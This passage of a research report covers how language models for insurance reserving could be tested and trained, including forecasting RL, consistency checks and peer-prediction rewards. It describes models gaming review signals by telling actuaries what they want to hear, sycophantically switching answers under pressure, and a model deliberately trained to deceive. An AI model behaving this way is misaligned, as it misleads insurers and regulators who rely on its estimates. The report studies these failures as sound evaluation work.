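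Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that forecasters on market questions receive the current market price. As of 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters had clearly beaten that price once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A reserving test could use the same standard by giving the model the booked reserve and scoring only how much the model improves on it.

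ForecastBench can rank systems quickly because many of its questions have answers within weeks. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects numerical forecasts of economic statistics before their official release. A tester could similarly collect forecasts of insurers' payments in the coming year, by accident year, before the insurers file their annual statements. That test would avoid leakage and take about a year, but it would not show whether the model's estimate of the ultimate was right.

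### Simulated claims with a known ultimate

With simulated claims, a tester doesn't have to wait for the outcomes, and no model can have read about them. The tester can also generate many possible claims histories, whereas real data contains only one for each insurer. In *Back-testing the chain-ladder method* (2019), Andrea Gabrielli and Mario Wüthrich simulated many claims tables, including the half that is normally still unknown, and measured how the chain ladder performed across them.

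SynthETIC, an open-source simulator by Benjamin Avanzi and colleagues, builds each claim in stages. It draws the accident date, the claim size, the delay before someone reports the claim, the time to settlement and the pattern of payments, then adds inflation. The user can change any stage. A companion program, SPLICE, adds the case reserves that handlers would have set and later revised.

With such a tool, a tester could make two versions of the van and lorry insurer, one with stronger case reserves and one with longer litigation. The tester could adjust them until their tables of reported claims looked alike but their true ultimates were $28.8 million and $31.8 million respectively. A model that also received payments and closure counts should move towards the right answer in each version. One that answered $30.0 million both times would be averaging the past factors without looking for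 the cause.

The tester can also remove luck from the score by having the simulator play out the years after the valuation date 10,000 times. If single outcomes have a standard deviation of 10%, their average has a standard error of only 0.1%, so the tester can compare the model's estimate with the expected cost instead of a single outcome.

However, the simulator's designer decides what can go wrong. If the test has only two versions, the model only has to tell them apart, whereas a real actuary would also have to consider a change in the mix of vans and lorries. The settings can also determine which method performs best. *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026) made its comparison with the chain ladder in a simple SPLICE setting where the chain ladder should do very well. That is a demanding test for a new method, but a setting with sudden changes would have favoured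 a method that could adapt.

These simulators also produce only numbers, not memos. A tester could have a language model write the claims manager's instruction, but it would probably describe the change more clearly than a busy claims department. Real handlers might also apply the instruction late, or only to some claims. A model that misses a clean, planted change is unlikely to detect a messy one, so simulation is a good way to find weak models, but a pass is much weaker evidence of how a model would perform on real files.

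### Training on resolved forecasts

Developers can use past outcomes to train a model as well as to test it. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events.

1. They collected 10,000 questions with known answers and put them in date order.
2. For each question they picked a random date while betting was still open, and gave the model news headlines from before that date.
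3. The model wrote several responses, each ending in a probability *p* that the event would happen.
4. A program scored each response as −(p − y)², where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score with a minus sign, so higher is better.
5. The training algorithm made the better responses more likely, and moved on to the next question.

The model saw each question only once. When it saw questions again, it learned the answers instead of how to forecast.

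DeepSeek's formula for comparing responses caused problems here because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has an 85% chance of happening, and the model's four responses are 90%, 92%, 94% and 96%. All are too high, so training should favour 90%, the closest. The table shows what happens to the 96% response.

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average, weighted 85% and 15% |
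|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group average | +0.0038 | −0.0562 | −0.005 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | +1.20 | −1.35 | +0.82 |

Without the division, the rare large penalty outweighs the frequent small gains, and the model becomes less confident. The division gives both results about the same weight, so the model moves towards 96% and beyond. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it. A developer who trained a reserving model with DeepSeek's formula could end up with ranges that are too narrow for the same reason.

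The best result came from training with a related algorithm and 100,000 extra computer-generated questions, then combining seven forecasts per question. On 1,265 later questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190, where lower is better. That beat the untrained model (0.215) and OpenAI's much larger o1 (0.202), but was well behind the market price set by people betting (0.151).

Several teams have since extended the method. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) needed only 5,120 computer-generated questions, whose outcomes were known within days or weeks. On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, their model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and the average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies halved. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes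 training a model on about 10,000 questions. Its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally ahead of the best general models in the comparison. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

In these projects the model worked from evidence that had been gathered for it before training began. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search for evidence during training and used filters to block anything published after the forecast date. They used 2,113 questions with outcomes 7 to 90 days away. The model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it searched less often.

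Afifi and colleagues also report that the trained model beat four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, but this is a weaker result than the improvement in calibration. The closest of the four scored 0.256 to the trained model's 0.254 (lower is better), and answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, better than all five. The test was hard because the researchers chose questions on which the market was undecided and withheld its price, but the market itself scored 0.189.

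### What would have to hold for long-tailed claims

The reward would be fairly easy to apply to insurance. A developer could turn a reserve estimate into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ultimate will exceed $28 million, $30 million or $32 million. For the van and lorry insurer, the answers are yes, yes and no. The developer could also reward a full distribution directly, using the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores over every possible threshold.

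Timing is a much larger obstacle. In *Future-as-Label*, every training outcome came after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model could not have memorised it. For claims that take seven years to settle, a model whose training data end in 2026 would have its first clean outcomes in 2033. The developers of *OpenForecaster*, another trained forecaster, considered even a wait of weeks too long.

Training on old claims instead would bring leakage back, with a worse effect than an inflated test score, because the developer would be rewarding the model for using leaked information. If remembering that claims costs rose after 2020 improves its estimates for 2020, the model learns to rely on memory, which can't help with an accident year whose future nobody knows.

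Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on one event carries what it learned into forecasts of other events from the same period. To prevent this, an insurer that trained a model on estimates from 2010 and their outcomes from 2017 could test it only on estimates from 2018 or later. The outcomes for the 2018 estimates would arrive in 2025, so one round of training and testing would use 15 years of records.

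Few insurers have enough separate outcomes for training. Troyer's backtest of commercial motor covers 47 insurers, each with nine accident years still developing at the end of 1997. That makes 423 outcomes, a fifth of the smallest training set above, and the same shocks affected many of them. Cutting the tables at more dates produces more questions, but they are about the same claims. The quality of the questions also matters. *Curating the Future* reports that training on computer-generated questions lowered performance until its developers selected them carefully.

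The training files would also need the evidence behind the numbers, such as claims managers' memos. In the Thinking Machines post, training improved the score by 7 points when the model had research on each question and special forecasting tools, but by only 3 without them. If a reserving model were trained only on claims tables, it could learn how much growth to expect on average, but not when a memo should change the answer.

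Forecasting over a shorter horizon would reduce the wait. The growth in reported claims between 24 and 36 months is known after a year, and it accounted for most of the error in Estimate A. *FutureWorld* (2026) already trains a forecasting agent on a live stream of questions and rewards it as the answers arrive. An insurer could do the same each year with its newest figures, without leakage. But the model would get no reward for forecasting development after 36 months, when longer litigation may add the most cost.

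Simulated claims could make up for a shortage of real ones, but the model might learn the simulator's rules. An insurer could limit that risk by training on simulated claims, testing regularly on its own closed files, and stopping when results on the real claims no longer improve. There is still little evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one setting to another. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody had yet tested whether the skill of one forecaster, trained on tens of thousands of news questions, carried over to expert tournaments or real-money bets.

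## Signals available before the outcome: review, revision and consistency

An insurer has some evidence about an estimate long before the claims settle. Colleagues and regulators may review the estimate early on, and within a year the insurer can compare it with the claims that have arrived. A tester can also ask a model related questions and compare the answers the same day. These signals come early because they measure something other than the final cost, so a model trained on one of them could raise its score without improving its estimates.

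| Signal | What the tester records | When it arrives | What it measures | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual versus expected | Forecast and actual growth in claims | 3 to 12 months | The next step in development | Forecast next year well and neglect later years |
| Review and approval | Objections and changes to the figure | Days to a year | Whether reviewers accept the figure | Choose figures that reviewers rarely question |
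| Edits and overrides | The AI draft, the final figure and the reason | Hours to weeks | Whether the actuary agrees | Guess what the actuary wants |
| Consistency tests | Answers to related questions | Minutes | Whether the answers fit together | Give the same stock answer every time |
| Peer prediction | Several answers, compared with one another | Minutes | Whether answers are honest and informative | Settle on a shared answer |

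### Actual against expected claims

Every reserve estimate implies a forecast of how much claims will grow over the next year. Actuaries check it by comparing actual with expected growth, which Shapland (2024), in *The Actuary and Enterprise Risk Management*, includes in the regular monitoring of reserves. For the van and lorry insurer, Estimate A's factor of 1.20 implies $4.0 million of new reported claims in the next twelve months, and Estimate B's 1.325 implies $6.5 million. *Evaluation*, a set of actuarial study notes, gives a formula that also works for other methods:

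expected growth = (ultimate − reported) × (share reported next year − share reported now) / (1 − share reported now)

The Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimate of $28.67 million assumes that the insurer has two thirds of the ultimate on its books at 24 months and 83.3% at 36 months. Half of the remaining $8.67 million, or $4.33 million, should therefore be added by 36 months.

If the actual figure is $6.1 million, B's forecast was $0.4 million too high and A's was $2.1 million too low. How strongly this supports B's reading depends on how much growth normally varies. If growth varies around each forecast with a standard deviation of $2.0 million, the actuary who gave A's reading a 70% chance and B's 30% should raise the probability of B's reading to only 42%. With a standard deviation of $1.0 million, the probability rises to 78%.

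Even strong evidence of this kind concerns only one assumption, the growth factor from 24 to 36 months. Reported claims are now $26.1 million. Further growth by a factor of 1.20 would bring the ultimate to $31.3 million, close to Estimate B, while a factor of 1.10 would bring it to $28.7 million, almost exactly Estimate A. *Evaluation* lists three explanations for higher claims than expected, and each has a different effect on Estimate A.

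| Explanation for the extra $2.1m | Growth still to come after 36 months | Ultimate |
|---|---|---|
| People reported claims sooner | $2.7m | $28.8m |
| One unusually large claim | $4.8m | $30.9m |
| The whole accident year is worse | $5.2m | $31.3m |

A model rewarded only for matching actual growth could still pick any factor it liked for the later years.

Totals can also hide errors. In an example from *How to monitor loss development* (2026), a paper by the actuarial consulting firm Milliman, total claims growth across five policy years was 7.7% above expectation, but growth was 322% above expectation for 2021 and 49% below it for 2022. A tester should therefore score each year separately. Milliman adds that comparing actual with expected growth shows whether development is unusual, but not why.

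The tester can also use the next revision of the estimate as a signal, after separating it from other changes in the reserve. In Milliman's second example, the reserve rises by $1.2 million over a year. New business adds $6.8 million and payments remove $6.7 million, so the remaining $1.1 million comes from changed estimates for earlier years.

Testing whether a model's revisions are predictable is better than rewarding small ones, which would teach it to keep its old figure whatever happened. If an estimate of the mean uses all the evidence available each time, later revisions should average zero, so repeated increases across many accident years suggest that the estimator responds too slowly. Scarth, Jain and Cerchiara (2020) describe a method, the Actuary-in-the-Box, for estimating the size of revision to expect from chance. It simulates another year of claims many times and applies the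 same reserving formula to each result.

### Survival under scrutiny

Tesora's preferred signal was whether a number stayed unchanged through three months of regulatory scrutiny. Insurers have similar internal signals. A second actuary often reviews an estimate before it leaves the department, and the auditor's actuaries may test the reserve later. Records of these reviews are usually private, but much of the correspondence about US insurance rates is public. Insurers submit proposed rates through SERFF, the System for Electronic Rate and Form Filing, and a regulator with questions sends an objection letter.

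ZestyAI's *How Long Does It Take to Get a P&C Rate Filing Approved?* (2026) covers 20,183 filings approved in the year to 8 May 2026. Regulators objected to 44% of them at least once and sent more than 35,000 letters. An objection added a median of 38 days. ZestyAI sells software for analysing filings, so it has an interest in presenting objections as costly and avoidable, but the counts are still useful.

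S&P Global's *SNL Insurance Product Filings* is a commercial dataset of the rates, rules and forms that insurers submit through the same system. Milliman used language models to find common themes in home insurance filings from California, New York and Texas, and had lawyers, actuaries and former regulators review the results. No published study appears to have used objection letters to score or train a model's actuarial judgement.

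The result of a regulator's review depends heavily on the state, which makes it harder to use as a signal. The median personal motor filing took 246 days in California and zero in Wisconsin, according to ZestyAI. Every California home insurance filing in the data drew an objection. A trend of 4.2% would probably pass review in Wisconsin whether or not it was right, because most reviews there end almost immediately.

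Many objections also have nothing to do with judgement. Ohio's regulator, for example, asks for a particular form with the insurer's profit and loss data. ZestyAI's *Why P&C Rate Filing Delays Cost the Industry $72.8 Million a Day* (2026) reports that the largest category of objections causing delay is procedural. A model rewarded for avoiding objections would learn to attach the form, which is useful but doesn't improve its trend selection.

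Three months is also too short for some filings. Actuarial Review's *The Search for the Rate Filing Fast Lane* quotes an actuary who has seen filings go through six or seven rounds of questions, which can take up to 12 months. The Insurance Research Council's *Rate Regulation in Homeowners Insurance* (2025) finds that approval became more cumbersome between 2010 and 2024. Whether a filing passes the test could therefore depend on the year it is submitted.

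Approval would be a biased label even if every state worked at the same pace. Reviewers have limited time and check only some assumptions, so a figure may be approved because nobody checked it. They also negotiate. New York limits how much an individual customer's premium can rise, and if an insurer cut a sound rate to meet that limit, the record would make the original rate look like a mistake. A regulator's actuary who learned from the same textbooks and industry data as the insurer's may share the insurer's mistakes. Good documentation can also persuade a reviewer to accept a bad assumption.

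The bias may also favour trends that are too low, as in Tesora's example. US regulators have to guard against rates that are too low as well as too high, but they object to more than half of home and personal motor filings and only 34% of commercial property filings. ZestyAI attributes the difference to heavier scrutiny of prices that consumers pay. A trend that is too low reduces the premium, so a regulator worried about consumers has less reason to challenge it.

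A trend that survives review unchanged may be only slightly more likely to be sound than any other filed trend. Suppose, for example, that 80% of filed trends are sound, and that reviewers change 30% of the unsound ones and, through negotiation, 10% of the sound ones. Then 84% of the unchanged trends are sound. ZestyAI also excluded withdrawn filings, so its data omit some of the clearest failures.

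A model might learn a shortcut that insurers already use. Insurance Journal's *Regulator Objections Quantified* (2026), citing ZestyAI, reports that insurers file simpler rates to get through review faster, although these rates can be less accurate.

Regulators' objection letters would be more useful to a tester than their approvals. When a regulator asks for evidence behind the trend in a filing, the letter identifies a specific weakness, and the insurer's reply shows whether it had any evidence. Researchers could then check which objections predicted trouble. The NAIC suggests that researchers link SERFF to financial data to compare what insurers requested with what they later reserved or paid. For injury claims, it would take years to see the outcomes of new filings, but researchers could use old filings whose outcomes are already known.

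### Edits and overrides

When a model drafts an insurer's estimates, the insurer gets a quicker signal each time an actuary changes a draft. Suppose the model drafts a factor of 1.25 and the actuary raises it to 1.325 because cases are taking longer to settle. The log then contains a $1.8 million correction and the reason for it, perhaps on the same day. A developer could train the model to prefer the corrected version.

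The reason for selecting a factor matters as much as any later correction to it. Tesora recommends recording the reason for each selection, the alternatives considered, the previous selection and who approved the change. In its example of a wrong trend, the analyst has left by the time the error appears, and the file note reads "rolled forward from prior".

An unchanged draft is harder to interpret, because the actuary may have agreed with it or may not have checked it. To estimate how often actuaries miss errors, the insurer can plant some in test drafts. If actuaries correct six out of ten, they probably also miss about 40% of similar errors in ordinary work. For a random sample of files, actuaries can also record their own figure before seeing the model's.

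A model could also raise its acceptance rate by telling the actuary what it thinks they want to hear. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, found that before fine-tuning, a model changed 23% of its answers to true-or-false questions when a user pressed it. If a chief actuary mentions preferring Estimate A and the model switches to it, the log will record agreement.

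The insurer can later check whether the edits helped. If claims grow by $6.1 million, the estimate based on the actuary's 1.325 was $0.4 million too high, and the one based on the model's 1.25 was $1.1 million too low. Repeating this check over many files would show which actuaries' overrides are worth learning from.

### Asking the same question in different ways

A tester can check a model's consistency without a reviewer or any new claims. The reserve should stay the same when the tester rewords the request, changes the order of the documents or gives the figures in thousands instead of millions. The tester can also ask for separate estimates for each part of the business. If a model estimates $18.0 million for a book of vans and lorries, but $7.5 million for the vans and $12.0 million for the lorries, the parts add up to $1.5 million more than the whole, so at least one estimate is wrong.

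Every version of the split test must include the same data, because learning the mix of vans and lorries could justifiably change the estimated total. The tester must also ask for means, since the medians or 75th percentiles of two parts need not add up to the same measure for the whole.

Most of the evidence comes from models that forecast events. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts against ten rules of probability. One rule is that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, failed this check 58% of the time on questions from forecasting sites. A pair of forecasts failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

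They then compared inconsistency with forecasting error. A correlation near 1 means that the less consistent forecasters were also the less accurate ones.

| Rule | Correlation on forecasting-site questions | Correlation on news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chance of A + chance of not-A = 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same answer after rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |

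The rule in the top row looks the most promising for reserving. A tester could ask a model for the probability that litigation is lengthening, the probability that the ultimate exceeds $30 million if it is, and the probability that both are true. But the correlation between consistency and accuracy arises partly because more capable models tend to be better at both, so it is weaker evidence that consistency can identify the more accurate of two equally capable models.

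Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 newer models on share prices. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money from a forecaster whatever happens. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 81.67% to the two combined. Someone who bought a third of a unit of each separate bet and sold a third of the combined one would gain 0.011 in every outcome. Andrews and Sarkar measured inconsistency by the largest guaranteed gain of this kind.

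The measure varied about a hundredfold between models, far more than accuracy did, and the models' rankings on the two had a correlation of 0.91. The measure also works for events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, and Andrews and Sarkar applied it to returns up to ten years ahead. An insurer could therefore use it on injury claims without waiting for their outcomes.

Irrelevant details made one model's forecasts less consistent. Telling it that the user's phone battery was at 70%, for instance, had a significant effect. Stray numbers in an email might similarly affect an AI model that estimates reserves, so a tester should add some to the file.

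*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) had found that most models were already reliably consistent in their logic. The way the testers asked their questions may explain part of the difference. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a share in one prompt, instead of asking each separately, the inconsistency almost disappeared. An insurer whose staff ask a model about the same claims in separate conversations should also test its consistency in separate conversations.

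Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of these checks. A reserving model could do the same by always using the five-year average, which gives $18.0 million however the tester words the request. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy chosen rules. It became more consistent on those rules, but not reliably more accurate.

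*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a training penalty for inconsistency, to be used alongside other rewards because a consistent model can still hold terrible beliefs. Estimates A and B are each consistent, so the penalty could not be used to choose between them. But it could discourage a model from assuming stronger case reserves in one answer and longer litigation in the next.

### Rewards from comparing answers

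Peer prediction scores each answer by how it relates to other people's answers, without using the truth. The best-known version is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004. Everyone gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The serum rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted:

information score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

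The average is a geometric mean. A second score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, rewards people for predicting the group accurately:

prediction score = sum over the answers of actual share × ln(own predicted share / actual share)

Suppose ten actuaries choose between the two readings of the van and lorry insurer's claims. Six choose A, and each predicts that 20% of the group will choose B. The other four choose B, and each predicts that 40% of the group will choose B.

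| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 71.3% | −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.28 |
| B | 40% | 26.4% | +0.42 | 0 | +0.42 |

B wins even though most of the group chose A. The idea is that an actuary who has seen signs of longer litigation will expect some colleagues to have seen them too. That actuary should therefore expect B to be more common than the group as a whole predicts, and so can do best by answering honestly. The proof assumes a large group whose members started with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have seen.

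Lehmann (2024) reviews the many variants that followed and suggests that simple mechanisms may be easier to test and apply. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a variant in which a separate model estimates the probability of one participant's answer, then estimates it again after being given a second participant's answer. If the probability rises from 30% to 45%, the second participant receives a score of ln(0.45/0.30), or 0.41.

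Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with these scores. The retrained model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. Training with a 7-billion-parameter AI judge worked less well. This is promising for an insurer whose reviewers have less expertise than the model they are checking. But the questions came from fields such as mathematics and science, where the researchers could check the answers afterwards.

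Mytsyk and colleagues used Prelec's Bayesian truth serum as a training reward. They treated a group of responses from one model as the respondents, so the reward fitted into DeepSeek's method of comparing responses to the same question. The share of answers that the model changed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The improvement disappeared when they removed the prediction score.

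In a reserving department, such training might stop a model from abandoning Estimate B because the chief actuary prefers A, but it would not show whether B is right. Mytsyk and colleagues note that the answers in their setting reflect what the model believes, which may not be true. If nine out of ten responses share a mistake and the group predicted that only 85% would, the mistake gets a positive information score.

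Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) assumes that models running separately make independent errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models and found otherwise. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Their formula for how often two models accept the same false claim uses each model's error rate, *p*, and the correlation between their errors, ρ:

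shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while instead lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Using the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The actual reduction from mixing families was smaller, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it disappeared when they used another method of reading the models.

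Agreement among models is useful when they make different errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement across models was better than a single model's check at choosing among 12 candidate solutions to reasoning problems. But *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that discussion led some small models to agree confidently on false claims. A tester should therefore collect every answer before the models see each other's.

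The tester could also give each model different evidence, such as handlers' notes for one and court records for another, so that their answers depend less on the same documents. The models would still share habits learned in training. If every model uses the five-year average when the evidence is unclear, and predicts that the others will too, each scores zero under Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, and that score does not fall if the claims turn out to cost more than the average.
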